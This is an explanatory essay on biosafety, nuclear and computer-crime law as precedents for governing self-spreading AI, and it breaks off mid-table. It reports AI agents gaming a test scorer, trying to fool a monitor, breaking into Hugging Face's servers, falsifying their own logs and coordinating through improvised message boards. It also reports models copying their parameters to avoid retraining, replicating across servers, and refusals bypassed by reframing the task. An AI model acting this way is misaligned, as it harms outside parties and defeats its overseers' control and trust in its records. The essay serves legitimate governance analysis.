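# Laws on self-spreading technologies as precedents for governing misaligned AI

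## What is a self-propagating artifact, and what can its law teach about AI?

A self-propagating artifact is a human-made thing that makes working copies of itself, or spreads its effects, without a new human act each time. Examples include genetically modified organisms that breed in the wild; computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine; and gene drives, which are genetic elements that more than half of an organism's offspring inherit and that can therefore spread through a population. Nuclear power plants also count because an accident can spread radioactive material. Governments have written law for such things since the 1950s, and much of it concerns unintended harm. AI now raises the same problem. AI agents are models connected to tools that let them run commands and use other computers. A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims its developers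 and users did not intend, may do damage even though nobody meant it to.

The words "without a new human act each time" exclude technologies that people have to copy, such as the strong encryption software that spread abroad in the 1990s despite American export controls. They also exclude an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run, because the file does not copy itself. They do not exclude an agent that gets hold of a server, installs a model there and starts it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication by an AI agent as setting up a complete, functional replica on other machines without human supervision. Many researchers call this autonomous replication.

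### Copies, effects and choices

Three properties are easy to confuse: making copies, spreading physical effects, and choosing actions. A modified mosquito makes copies by having offspring, and a worm does so by installing itself on the next machine. A wrecked reactor spreads physical effects when the wind carries its radioactive material across a border. An AI agent chooses its next step based on what it has just observed, so if one route fails it can try another, whereas a classic worm runs the code its author wrote. Animals also choose actions in their way, but a mosquito doesn't understand that a net is there to stop it.

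A nuclear plant has only the second property. Fallout thins out and decays rather than multiplying, and the plant has no aims. The comparison is still useful because nuclear law addresses harm that crosses borders without anyone intending it and that may ruin people who had no dealings with the operator. An AI system outside its developer's control could cause the same kind of harm. Nuclear law is therefore a reasonable source of rules on warning and compensation, but a poor one for rules on stopping something that multiplies, which biosafety law covers. Neither body of law was written for an artifact that plans its way around barriers, so anyone applying them to AI has to account for that.

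### When spread sustains itself

Whether a population of self-copying things grows or dies out depends on R, the average number of new working copies each copy makes before something removes it. Epidemiologists took this number from demographers, who counted offspring, and use it for infections. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) explain in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that an outbreak should continue if R is above 1 and end if it is below 1.

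A starting population of N copies becomes N × Rⁿ after n generations. If R is 1.2, a single copy becomes 1.2²⁰, or about 38, after 20 generations. If R is 0.8, 100 copies shrink to about one in the same number of generations. By then, however, the shrinking population has produced nearly 400 new copies and the growing one only about 220. R shows whether a population is growing or shrinking, but it is a poor guide to the damage done so far. After another 20 generations, the growing population has nearly 1,500 copies and the shrinking one has almost certainly died out.

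R also doesn't measure how fast something spreads. Delamater and colleagues describe it as cases per case, which leaves open whether a generation takes a minute or a month. The same thing can also have a different R in different places. They cite a review that found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3, largely because people meet each other at different rates in different places. The "basic" number, R0, assumes that every potential host is susceptible, while the "effective" number takes existing defences into account. A law can hope to lower the effective number.

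Crawley and Tanaka (2026) apply the test to AI in *Ecology of AI Agents*. In their simplest model, each active agent makes one attempt per round to add agents, for example by stealing computing credentials or recruiting a running system. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost each round to shutdown, detection or an exhausted budget. The population grows when κq exceeds μ. Since an agent lasts 1/μ rounds on average, R is κq/μ. If a success adds two agents and a tenth of the population is lost each round, the population grows when more than 5% of attempts succeed. Better security lowers q, limits on available computing power lower κ, and faster detection raises μ. A containment rule can therefore work without stopping every attempt, provided it keeps R below 1.

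Copied parameters count toward the population only if they end up in an active system that can help enlarge it. A controller and its subagents count as one unit when they act as one system.

Crawley and Tanaka's second model is more worrying. If agents pool their work, their chance of success rises with their number, and so does R. A small group may then shrink while a large group of the same agents grows, which ecologists call the strong Allee effect. Some gene drives behave similarly. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* distinguishes "self-propagating" drives, which can reach most populations of a species, from threshold-dependent ones, which spread only after a large enough release. If AI agents behaved this way, a safety test on ten of them would not show that ten thousand are safe. Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a toy theory and do not estimate a threshold for any real system.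 They also hold the loss rate constant, although a larger population may well be easier to detect.

Conduct can spread between agents even when no model copies itself. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a version of R for harmful messages, R = k × p, where k is the number of agents that read a message and p is the probability that a reader both obeys it and passes it on. If everyone on a forum reads everything, k grows with membership. A message that one reader in ten obeys and passes on only replaces itself in a forum of eleven members, but spreads in a larger one. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured part of p by giving agents 20 test scenarios, first as normal tasks and then with another agent's half-finished unsafe work already in the context. Across four model configurations, agents carried out prohibited actions in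 0–5% of the normal runs and in 40–95% of the others. The experiment shows that agents will continue an unsafe plan they would seldom start, but it does not show a chain of agents passing one along. Still, a statute that forbade only the copying of model parameters would not cover this kind of spread.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

R does not measure fault, which most lawyers consider first. *TASRA* (2023) classifies large-scale AI risks by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether the actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. Three of the resulting situations need separate names.

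Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with a technology. Someone who launches a self-copying hacking agent to steal is misusing it, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to do this. In an accident, something fails and causes harm that no person or system was pursuing. The trading firm Knight Capital had one in 2012, when faulty software sent unintended orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. Misalignment differs from both because the harm comes from an AI system competently pursuing its own aim. The standard example is now the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents joined the intrusion, mainly to learn how an automated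 test was scoring them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misalignment more narrowly. An AI system is misaligned only when it does what it *knows* its developer did not intend; harm it causes without realising is a mistake. The Hugging Face case meets even this definition, since METR found that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. For legal purposes, the wider definition, any pursuit of unintended aims, is probably better because a court would not have to decide what a model knew. Some risks fit none of these categories. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* mentions the possibility that AI destabilises nuclear deterrence, which could happen with every system working as designed.

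Export controls show how much existing law depends on there being a wrongdoer. Officials applying them ask who will receive an item, in which country and for what use. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said the government was concerned about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards against illicit use, which is a concern about misuse. The article says the most likely legal basis was a power to require licences by private letter, which the Commerce Department normally uses against specific trading partners who may be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later.

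The order was an awkward fit even for its own purpose. People abroad use such models over the internet while the parameters stay on American servers, so, as Tech Policy Press put it, access to the capability crosses the border without possession of the technology. According to an analysis in Lawfare, it is doubtful that remote use is an "export" at all. Phillips-Robins, a lawyer quoted by Gizmodo, said that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products."

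Even if the order had worked perfectly and only Americans could use the models, a misaligned model would still have had the same unintended aims. The agents in the July intrusion were running in their own developer's evaluation, with no foreign customer involved. Controls on chips and parameters might help a little by reducing the number of badly secured places where a copy could run, but that would be a side effect of rules written to keep goods from the wrong people.

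Most computer-crime laws require a prosecutor to prove that a person intentionally, knowingly or recklessly gained access without permission or caused damage. This works against someone who releases a hacking agent to rob a bank. But if the agent broke in on its own initiative, there is no obvious defendant, because the law does not treat the agent as a person and its developer's staff did not intend the break-in. A prosecutor might still be able to show that the staff were reckless if they knew of the danger and went ahead anyway.

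### Two senses of precedent, and five tools

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a precedent in the strict sense is a court ruling that lower courts must follow on the same legal point. People also use the word for an earlier law that lawmakers may copy. Nuclear and biosafety treaties are precedents for AI only in this second sense, since a judge hearing a case about an AI agent doesn't have to apply a treaty on genetically modified maize. Computer-crime rulings can be precedents in the strict sense, because a decision about the author of a computer worm may bind a later court that applies the same statute to someone who released an AI agent.

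What lawmakers would copy comes down to five tools:

- Prior approval: nobody may release or operate the thing until an authority has looked at the risk and agreed.
- Containment: whoever holds it must keep it behind physical or technical barriers.
- Notification: whoever learns of a release or an accident must warn the authorities, and any state it may reach.
- Liability: a party whom the law names must pay for the damage, and under strict liability must pay even after taking reasonable care.
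- Criminal penalty: the state punishes a person who did a forbidden act with the required mental element.

Only punishment normally requires a guilty mind. Approval, containment and early warning directly affect spread. Approval determines whether there is a first copy, containment makes it harder for further copies to become established, and early warning helps defenders remove those copies sooner. Liability and punishment affect R only through what people do beforehand to avoid them.

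### Arguing from analogy

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for RAND, an American policy research organisation, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering to assess whether their governance offers sound precedents for AI. It concludes that "AI is like all these examples, and none of them." The most useful precedent depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs large resources and physical assets that inspectors can monitor, elements of nuclear governance may suit it, perhaps including an international agency. If AI poses minimal risks, the lightly governed Internet is the better model. If AI is both dangerous and easy to build, Vermeer leans towards genetic engineering, where researchers and trusted public bodies worked out common rules.

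Vermeer cites encryption as a reason to distrust any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model parameters. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades. Determined users abroad obtained it anyway, American firms lost business, and the deliberately weakened "export-grade" versions left security holes that outlasted the policy. Vermeer is nearly as doubtful about a pause in research. Biologists did observe a voluntary moratorium on some genetic experiments before their 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, but they were a small community that broadly agreed on the risks. When an open letter proposed a pause in AI development in 2023, even many of its signatories ignored it.

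These doubts don't rule out a looser use of history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Critics of the analogy object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect. Hatz replies that even where the technologies differ, a precedent can supply concepts, reveal possible failures and make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. Hatz adds that learning why a nuclear rule would fail for AI is useful too. That seems right as a case for studying precedents, but it doesn't show that a copied rule will work.

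Vermeer's table also leaves out whether a technology spreads by itself. It rates each technology on its security or safety risks, its military as well as civilian use, the barriers to developing it and the physical assets that a government could control. His four examples fall into different groups when sorted by how they spread. Encryption needs people to copy it, a modified microbe does not, and a reactor spreads only its effects. AI may be changing groups. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* argues that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to cheap, widely available hardware, which would push AI towards Vermeer's third scenario and away from the nuclear one.

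## Do AI systems already act or copy themselves beyond their developers' control?

AI systems already act beyond their developers' control. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test, though nobody had told them to go there. Models can also break into a weakly defended server, install a working copy of themselves and have that copy attack the next server, but in the demonstrations of this, researchers had asked them to do it. A law on escaping agents would therefore apply to cases that already exist, whereas one on self-copying would mostly prepare for future cases.

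### Four steps to a running copy

To replicate, an agent needs computing power, a model's parameters, and a way to start the model and keep it running. Early tests made computing power easy to get by giving the agent direct access to the target machine. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues showed that an agent with access to a computer's files could copy its own parameters and start a second instance. In a 2025 follow-up, Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, succeeded in 70% of attempts.

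The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in April 2025, covered all four steps but scored them separately. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries at a task. These scores are weak evidence of whether it could complete the whole sequence. A model with a 70% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only 24% of the time.

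In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each agent started on one machine with a single prompt. It had to break into a second machine through a deliberately flawed website, find login details there, and install a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. The table shows how many runs reached each stage on the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

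| Model | Took control of the target | Copied the parameters | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4 took over the target every time but almost never ended up with a working copy. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 usually did. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4 in about seven months. Both companies have built stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what current systems could do against the same targets.

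The 81% figure needs careful reading, though, because only the Qwen agents made true copies of themselves. The Claude agents had no access to Claude's parameters, which are on Anthropic's servers, so they and the GPT agents installed a copy of Qwen. They replicated their instructions and tools, but the copies ran on another developer's model. To copy itself, a Claude agent would first have to steal its own parameters, which the experiment did not test.

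GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of 82 runs, which lowered its success rate across all runs to about 15%. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs. These refusals offer little protection, because the researchers could often get around them by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

The copies could then make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Each target had a different kind of flaw. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

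By Crawley and Tanaka's test, a 6% success rate is enough for spread to sustain itself if each success adds one copy and defenders remove fewer than 6% of copies in the time an attempt takes. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and the Palisade researchers cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In ten days, a copy making one attempt an hour would make about 240 attempts and, at a 6% success rate, produce about 14 new copies.

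That sum assumes an endless supply of targets like the ones in the test, which doesn't exist. The researchers gave the agent the target's address. Each website had one easy flaw and no further defences, and stored login details where real sites rarely keep them. Every target machine also had the expensive graphics chips that a large model needs. The researchers think that finding reachable, exploitable servers with such chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

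The evidence is weakest for the last step, keeping a copy running. The Palisade chain faced no defenders. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a tougher setting, in which an automated process periodically shuts down services that the agent has deployed, to test whether the threat of termination prompts it to replicate. A copy also needs computing power, which it must pay for or steal. Renting a machine big enough for the smaller Qwen models costs one or two dollars an hour, which a criminal could easily pay but a program without a bank account would struggle to.

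A model can also replicate without copying a file. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) studies models that must write out a program to build and train their offspring, including the text the offspring learns from. Unlike file copies, which are identical, offspring built this way can differ from their parents, as living organisms do, so natural selection can act on them. The researchers first tested the principle on models small enough to rebuild in every generation, with at most 1.2 million parameters, over 20,000 times fewer than the smallest Qwen model that replicated in the Palisade tests. They then turned to a pre-trained language model.

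### Would a model copy itself without being asked?

All of those agents were following instructions. Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts. Researchers can provoke attempts, however. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model copied out its own parameters in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents access to a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure, and over half of the models they tested tried to replicate.

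These situations are contrived, and it's hard to know how often similar ones arise in ordinary use. The lack of spontaneous attempts is somewhat reassuring, but that evidence predates the models that broke into Hugging Face, one of which OpenAI had trained specifically to be persistent.

A person may also deliberately use an AI system to spread software. Criminals can have the system write ordinary malware, which then runs as a fixed program, or they can launch a self-copying agent and let it choose its own route. Both are misuse, and the Palisade experiment is closer to the second than to an agent acting on its own initiative. Starting the spread is also much easier for a person, who can choose an open-weight model, rent the first machine and supply a list of targets. A rogue system built on a leading company's model would have to obtain the model's parameters and find hardware big enough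 to run them. If a self-copying agent does spread in the wild, a person will probably have launched the first one deliberately.

Developers have meanwhile given replication less weight in their own safety rules. Anthropic once listed it as a capability that would trigger stronger safeguards, then demoted it to a "checkpoint", and dropped it from its thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

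### The July 2026 intrusion

The Hugging Face case began during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working in groups. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other.

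There had been warnings. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on a shared internal software service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By the end of May some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the shared service caused an outage. OpenAI took the service offline, found that agents had gained administrator access, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

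The next day it launched tens of thousands of agents. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had gathered on a new message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, because the flaw they were told to exploit was not exploitable, but they still sought a passing score.

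Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to every task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they tried to fool it. Agents attacked the company Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. According to METR, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

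About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack got under way, METR found that over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical but joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group, and because they tended to help their "peers". METR also found clear signs in about 7% of the transcripts that agents had falsified parts of their own records. The tampering it saw was small in scale, but courts and regulators would normally rely on this kind of log.

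The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. By OpenAI's account, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and went from the first server to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They took passwords and keys, some internal data and four private code repositories. Arntz (2026), in *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*, reports that the complaint also describes roughly 17,600 hostile actions and two weeks of full-time repair work for Hugging Face's security team.

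Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help, as KQED reported. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data had been affected. An alarm led OpenAI staff to ExploitGym only on 19 July, and it concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI went public on 21 July.

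California's lawyers put it more harshly, writing that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The two versions differ little, because OpenAI's own alarm came six days after the attack had ended and did not point to Hugging Face.

METR's evidence on the agents' motives is unusually good because its investigators could read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Its evidence is weaker on events before and after 7–13 July. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which centred on those dates and left out the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which did much of the reading and made mistakes.

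### Did the agents sustain themselves?

The agents chose the target, and no human attacker directed the intrusion. But people had told the models to hack and had removed some of their safeguards, which is why California calls the attack foreseeable and objects to talk of "rogue" AI. That does not settle whether OpenAI is liable.

The case does not show self-sustaining copying. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI had started every one of them. OpenAI's chronology of the attack includes a small control program that agents installed on Hugging Face's servers, but no copying of model parameters. In METR's graphs, the number of agents on the message board grew when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and the attack slowed on 12 July after many runs had ended at once, whereas a self-sustaining population would have replaced the agents it lost.

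More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message, and each could read and reuse what the others had found. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access at OpenAI. Stopping every agent would not have been enough to end the activity, because later agents could continue it using what earlier ones had left behind.

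The agents were not hard to stop once somebody noticed them. Hugging Face locked them out, and OpenAI halted the evaluation within about a day of its alarm. OpenAI reported that the whole model family was shut down by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. This was a loss of control in the sense that the agents acted outside OpenAI's direction, but it is doubtful that it was one in the sense that nobody could readily stop them. OpenAI could not have switched the agents off if they had been running on other people's machines in several countries, as in the Palisade demonstration.

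IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places this incident and two others at Level 2 on the institute's scale of loss-of-control risk. One of the METR investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last, in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

### The 80 incidents

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The number comes from OpenAI, which admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In introducing its case, the office does not define a loss of control or itemise the 80, so the figure does not establish that there were 80 break-ins on the scale of July's. The office gives examples, including attacks on code databases, informational websites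 and foreign government databases of health information, and accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of the rest.

Journalists and independent researchers have described a few cases, though it is unclear whether these are among the 80. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggested to the researchers that staff had found out and shut the agents down. Two days after that report, Fortune (2026) described activity on more sites, including close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. These episodes were mostly a nuisance compared with the July attack, but they also involved agents using other people's property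 without permission.

OpenAI wrote that it had "started to see misalignment cause new types of real-world impact" in 2026, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company has responded to the lawsuit by saying that California singled it out over what its spokesman Drew Pusateri called "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

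A fair amount of evidence suggests that AI systems already act beyond their developers' control. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were each still investigating how their agents had compromised outside systems during testing. Anthropic has admitted that its models escaped a test environment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. In one of the IST cases, a Claude agent manipulated people during hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted.

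Some of the companies also share a weak point in Irregular, an outside firm that tests their models. Irregular left an OpenAI model connected to the internet by mistake, and the model broke into a website through a basic flaw. OpenAI says Irregular has reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same test environment.

Pusateri's reply supports rules for every developer better than it defends OpenAI. It doesn't explain why OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June, after its staff had traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board.

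## How does the Cartagena Protocol govern organisms that reproduce?

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty on the safe movement of genetically modified organisms between countries. Governments adopted it in Montreal in January 2000 as an addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), and it came into force in September 2003. By 2026 it had 173 Parties, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework*. It is the main treaty on human-made things that reproduce, and it combines prior approval, containment and early warning. Countries use the approval procedure but often fail to publish the results. The treaty also requires them to warn neighbours of an escape, but there is almost no public record of such warnings.

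### What counts as a living modified organism

The Protocol applies to living modified organisms (LMOs), which Article 3 defines by three conditions (Centre for International Law, *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, 2000). An LMO must be alive, meaning "capable of transferring or replicating genetic material". It must have a new combination of genetic material. It must also have gained that combination through modern biotechnology, which means manipulating DNA or RNA in the laboratory or fusing cells from different taxonomic families, in ways that overcome natural barriers and that traditional breeders do not use.

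Viruses and sterile organisms count as living under the Protocol. A sterile mosquito's cells still copy their DNA, and including it spares regulators an argument about whether the sterility is complete. Flour from modified maize can't replicate genetic material, so it is not an LMO. Zimbabwe applies this distinction when it imports grain from countries that grow modified crops. Its inspectors supervise the milling so that no living kernels get into the environment, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Review of consistency of information between the fourth national reports* (2024).

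The Protocol's definition of a living modified organism does not depend on anyone's purpose. A grass modified for golf courses qualifies, and so does a microbe modified as a weapon. This is the treaty's most useful idea for governing AI, because a regulator can establish what something is able to do without first finding a person who meant harm.

But the definition depends on how the organism was made. Exporters don't have to notify anyone before shipping a herbicide-resistant plant bred by traditional means, even if it spreads just as well as a modified one. Governments also disagree about whether a small genetic edit that adds no foreign DNA creates a "novel combination."

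### From notification to decision

The approval procedure, called advance informed agreement, applies before the first intentional shipment of an LMO from one Party to another, if the importer means to release the organism into the environment. Later shipments of the same LMO to the same country do not go through the procedure again, although that country may attach conditions or require a new risk assessment.

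The exporting state, or the exporter acting under that state's law, first sends a written notification to the importing state's biosafety authority. Annex I lists 15 items the notification must contain, including the parent and donor organisms, the modification and how it was made, the quantity, the intended use, an existing risk assessment, and suggestions for safe handling and emergencies. If the exporting state has banned the organism, the notification must give the reasons. The exporting state must also legally require the information to be accurate. British rules, for example, penalise an exporter who fails to notify or who supplies inaccurate information.

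The importing authority then has 90 days to acknowledge the notification, state whether it looks complete, and choose between its domestic procedure and the treaty's. If it chooses the treaty's, it must also tell the exporter within those 90 days whether the shipment must wait for written consent or may go ahead without further consent after at least 90 days.

If written consent is necessary, the authority has 270 days after receiving the notification to respond. It can approve the import, with or without conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information, or extend the deadline by a fixed time. Days spent waiting for information don't count, so if the authority asks a question on day 200 and the exporter takes 60 days to answer, the deadline moves to day 330. The authority must give reasons for any response except unconditional approval.

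In the CBD Secretariat's account, Costa Rica's responses to six notifications about modified cotton included most of these outcomes. Costa Rica approved two types with conditions and asked the exporters of three others for more information. It was close to approving the last type and told the exporter that it was extending the deadline.

A country does not consent to a shipment by missing a deadline. An overworked ministry that never answers the exporter's notification can still refuse. The exception is a state that has chosen, in its first reply, to let the shipment proceed without further consent. This default frustrates exporters, because a country can keep a product out by doing nothing, and the Protocol provides no penalty for lateness.

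An importing state may also change its decision when new scientific evidence appears, provided it gives reasons and informs earlier notifiers within 30 days. This power is weaker for organisms that reproduce than it would be for most goods, because withdrawing consent stops future shipments but does nothing about the descendants of organisms already imported.

### Deciding without scientific certainty

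Article 10(6) adopts the precautionary approach, which lets a state act against a possible serious harm before the science is settled. Lack of certainty about the extent of the harm a living modified organism might do "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision, as appropriate", to avoid or minimise that harm. A government may therefore refuse a modified fish even if nobody can show that it would displace native fish. It may also accept the fish, because the article sets no level of risk at which a state must be cautious.

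Article 10(6) goes further than its source, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which the Protocol reaffirms. It omits Principle 15's limits to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and to cost-effective measures.

A decision must still rest on a scientifically sound risk assessment. The importing state is responsible for the assessment but may require the exporter to carry it out and pay for it. This helps a country with few scientists, but it means relying on an exporter who wants the import approved.

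Annex III sets out how to assess the risk. Assessors identify new characteristics that might do harm in the environment where the organism is likely to live. They estimate how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, given how much contact the organism will have with that environment. They combine the two into an overall estimate and recommend whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. Where doubt remains, they can ask for more information or have the organism monitored after release. They compare the LMO with its unmodified parent, so for modified cotton they assess what the modification adds to the risks of cotton. They should not treat a lack of knowledge as proof of either danger or safety.

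Some provisions deal with reproduction directly. The exporter must describe habitats where the parent organisms "may persist or proliferate". Under Article 16, each Party must try to ensure that an LMO has been observed for a period suited to its life cycle or generation time before it is put to use. That period would be much longer for an oak than for a mosquito. But the Protocol does not require assessors to estimate R, the number of new copies each copy produces.

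The Parties are still working on the method. They adopted a decision on risk assessment at their October 2026 meeting in Yerevan, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

### Laboratories and grain ships

The procedure that applies to an LMO depends on its intended use, although the definition of an LMO does not. An organism bound for contained use is exempt from advance informed agreement if the work meets the importing state's standards. Contained use means work inside a facility or other physical structure, under measures that "effectively limit" the organism's contact with the outside environment and its impact there. The Parties have agreed that a field trial counts as a release unless it meets that definition, so a fence and a permit are not enough to make a trial contained use.

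Modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso show how the exemption for contained use works. In November 2016 Target Malaria, an international research project, sent eggs of a sterile-male strain from London to an insectary in Bobo-Dioulasso. The Protocol's approval procedure did not apply to the shipment because the eggs were for study in containment. In July 2019 the project released several thousand modified males in the village of Bana. These had hatched in Burkina Faso, so they were not imported for release and the procedure did not apply then either. The national biosafety agency had reviewed and approved both steps under Burkina Faso's own law. When a treaty's main check applies to imports, it can fail to cover the release of organisms bred inside the country from an earlier shipment. The released males were sterile, but researchers also work on gene drives, which could spread across borders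 without any shipment, making it much harder to decide who must consent.

A lighter rule applies to crops for food, animal feed or processing, which make up most of the trade in LMOs by volume. A Party that approves such a crop for domestic use must tell the others within 15 days through the Biosafety Clearing-House, Article 20's online database of laws, decisions and risk assessment summaries. Importing countries must then check the database and apply their own law. A developing country without such a law can declare that it will decide within 270 days on the basis of a risk assessment. The shipping documents need only state that the cargo "may contain" LMOs and is not meant for release into the environment.

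A maize kernel sold as food will still grow if someone plants it. In March 2019 Costa Rica learned that genetically modified maize was growing in farmers' fields. Officials traced it with laboratory tests and destroyed it, but they never found its source, so it's unclear whether it arrived as food or as smuggled seed. The CBD Secretariat's review, which includes this case, also describes a different gap in Indonesia. Exporters ship modified and ordinary soybeans mixed together, and importers don't apply for a safety assessment because they consider the cargo unmodified.

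### When an organism crosses by itself

Article 17 requires a Party to notify the Clearing-House and the states that may be affected "as soon as the Party knows" of a release on its territory that may lead to an unintentional border crossing. The notice should describe the organism, the estimated quantity, the date and circumstances of the release, the possible harm and ways of managing it, and name a contact. The Party must also consult those states immediately so that they can respond. The duty to notify extends to neighbours outside the treaty, but they have no such duty in return.

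The duty to notify applies only if the organism is likely to have significant adverse effects on biodiversity, taking account of human health. The Meeting of the Parties to the Cartagena Protocol repeated this limit in its working definition of "unintentional transboundary movement". Some limit is sensible, because few governments want an alert about every stray seed. But the state where the escape began is the first to judge whether the effects are likely to be significant, often before anyone has evidence, and it has reasons to prefer the conclusion that they will be minor.

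A shipment that breaks a Party's own biosafety law is an illegal movement under Article 25. The affected Party may ask the country of origin to take back or destroy the organisms and to bear the expense. Georgia has had illegal modified maize and beans destroyed or returned. This remedy works much better for cargo in a port than for a population living in a river. The Protocol left it to later negotiations to decide who pays for damage, and these produced a separate treaty on liability.

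### What the Parties report and what they publish

The CBD Secretariat compared national reports from 145 Parties with the records those Parties had put in the Clearing-House. The table shows how many Parties had reported events in their national reports but published nothing about them in the Clearing-House.

| Event | Parties that reported it | Of these, Parties that published no record |
|---|---|---|
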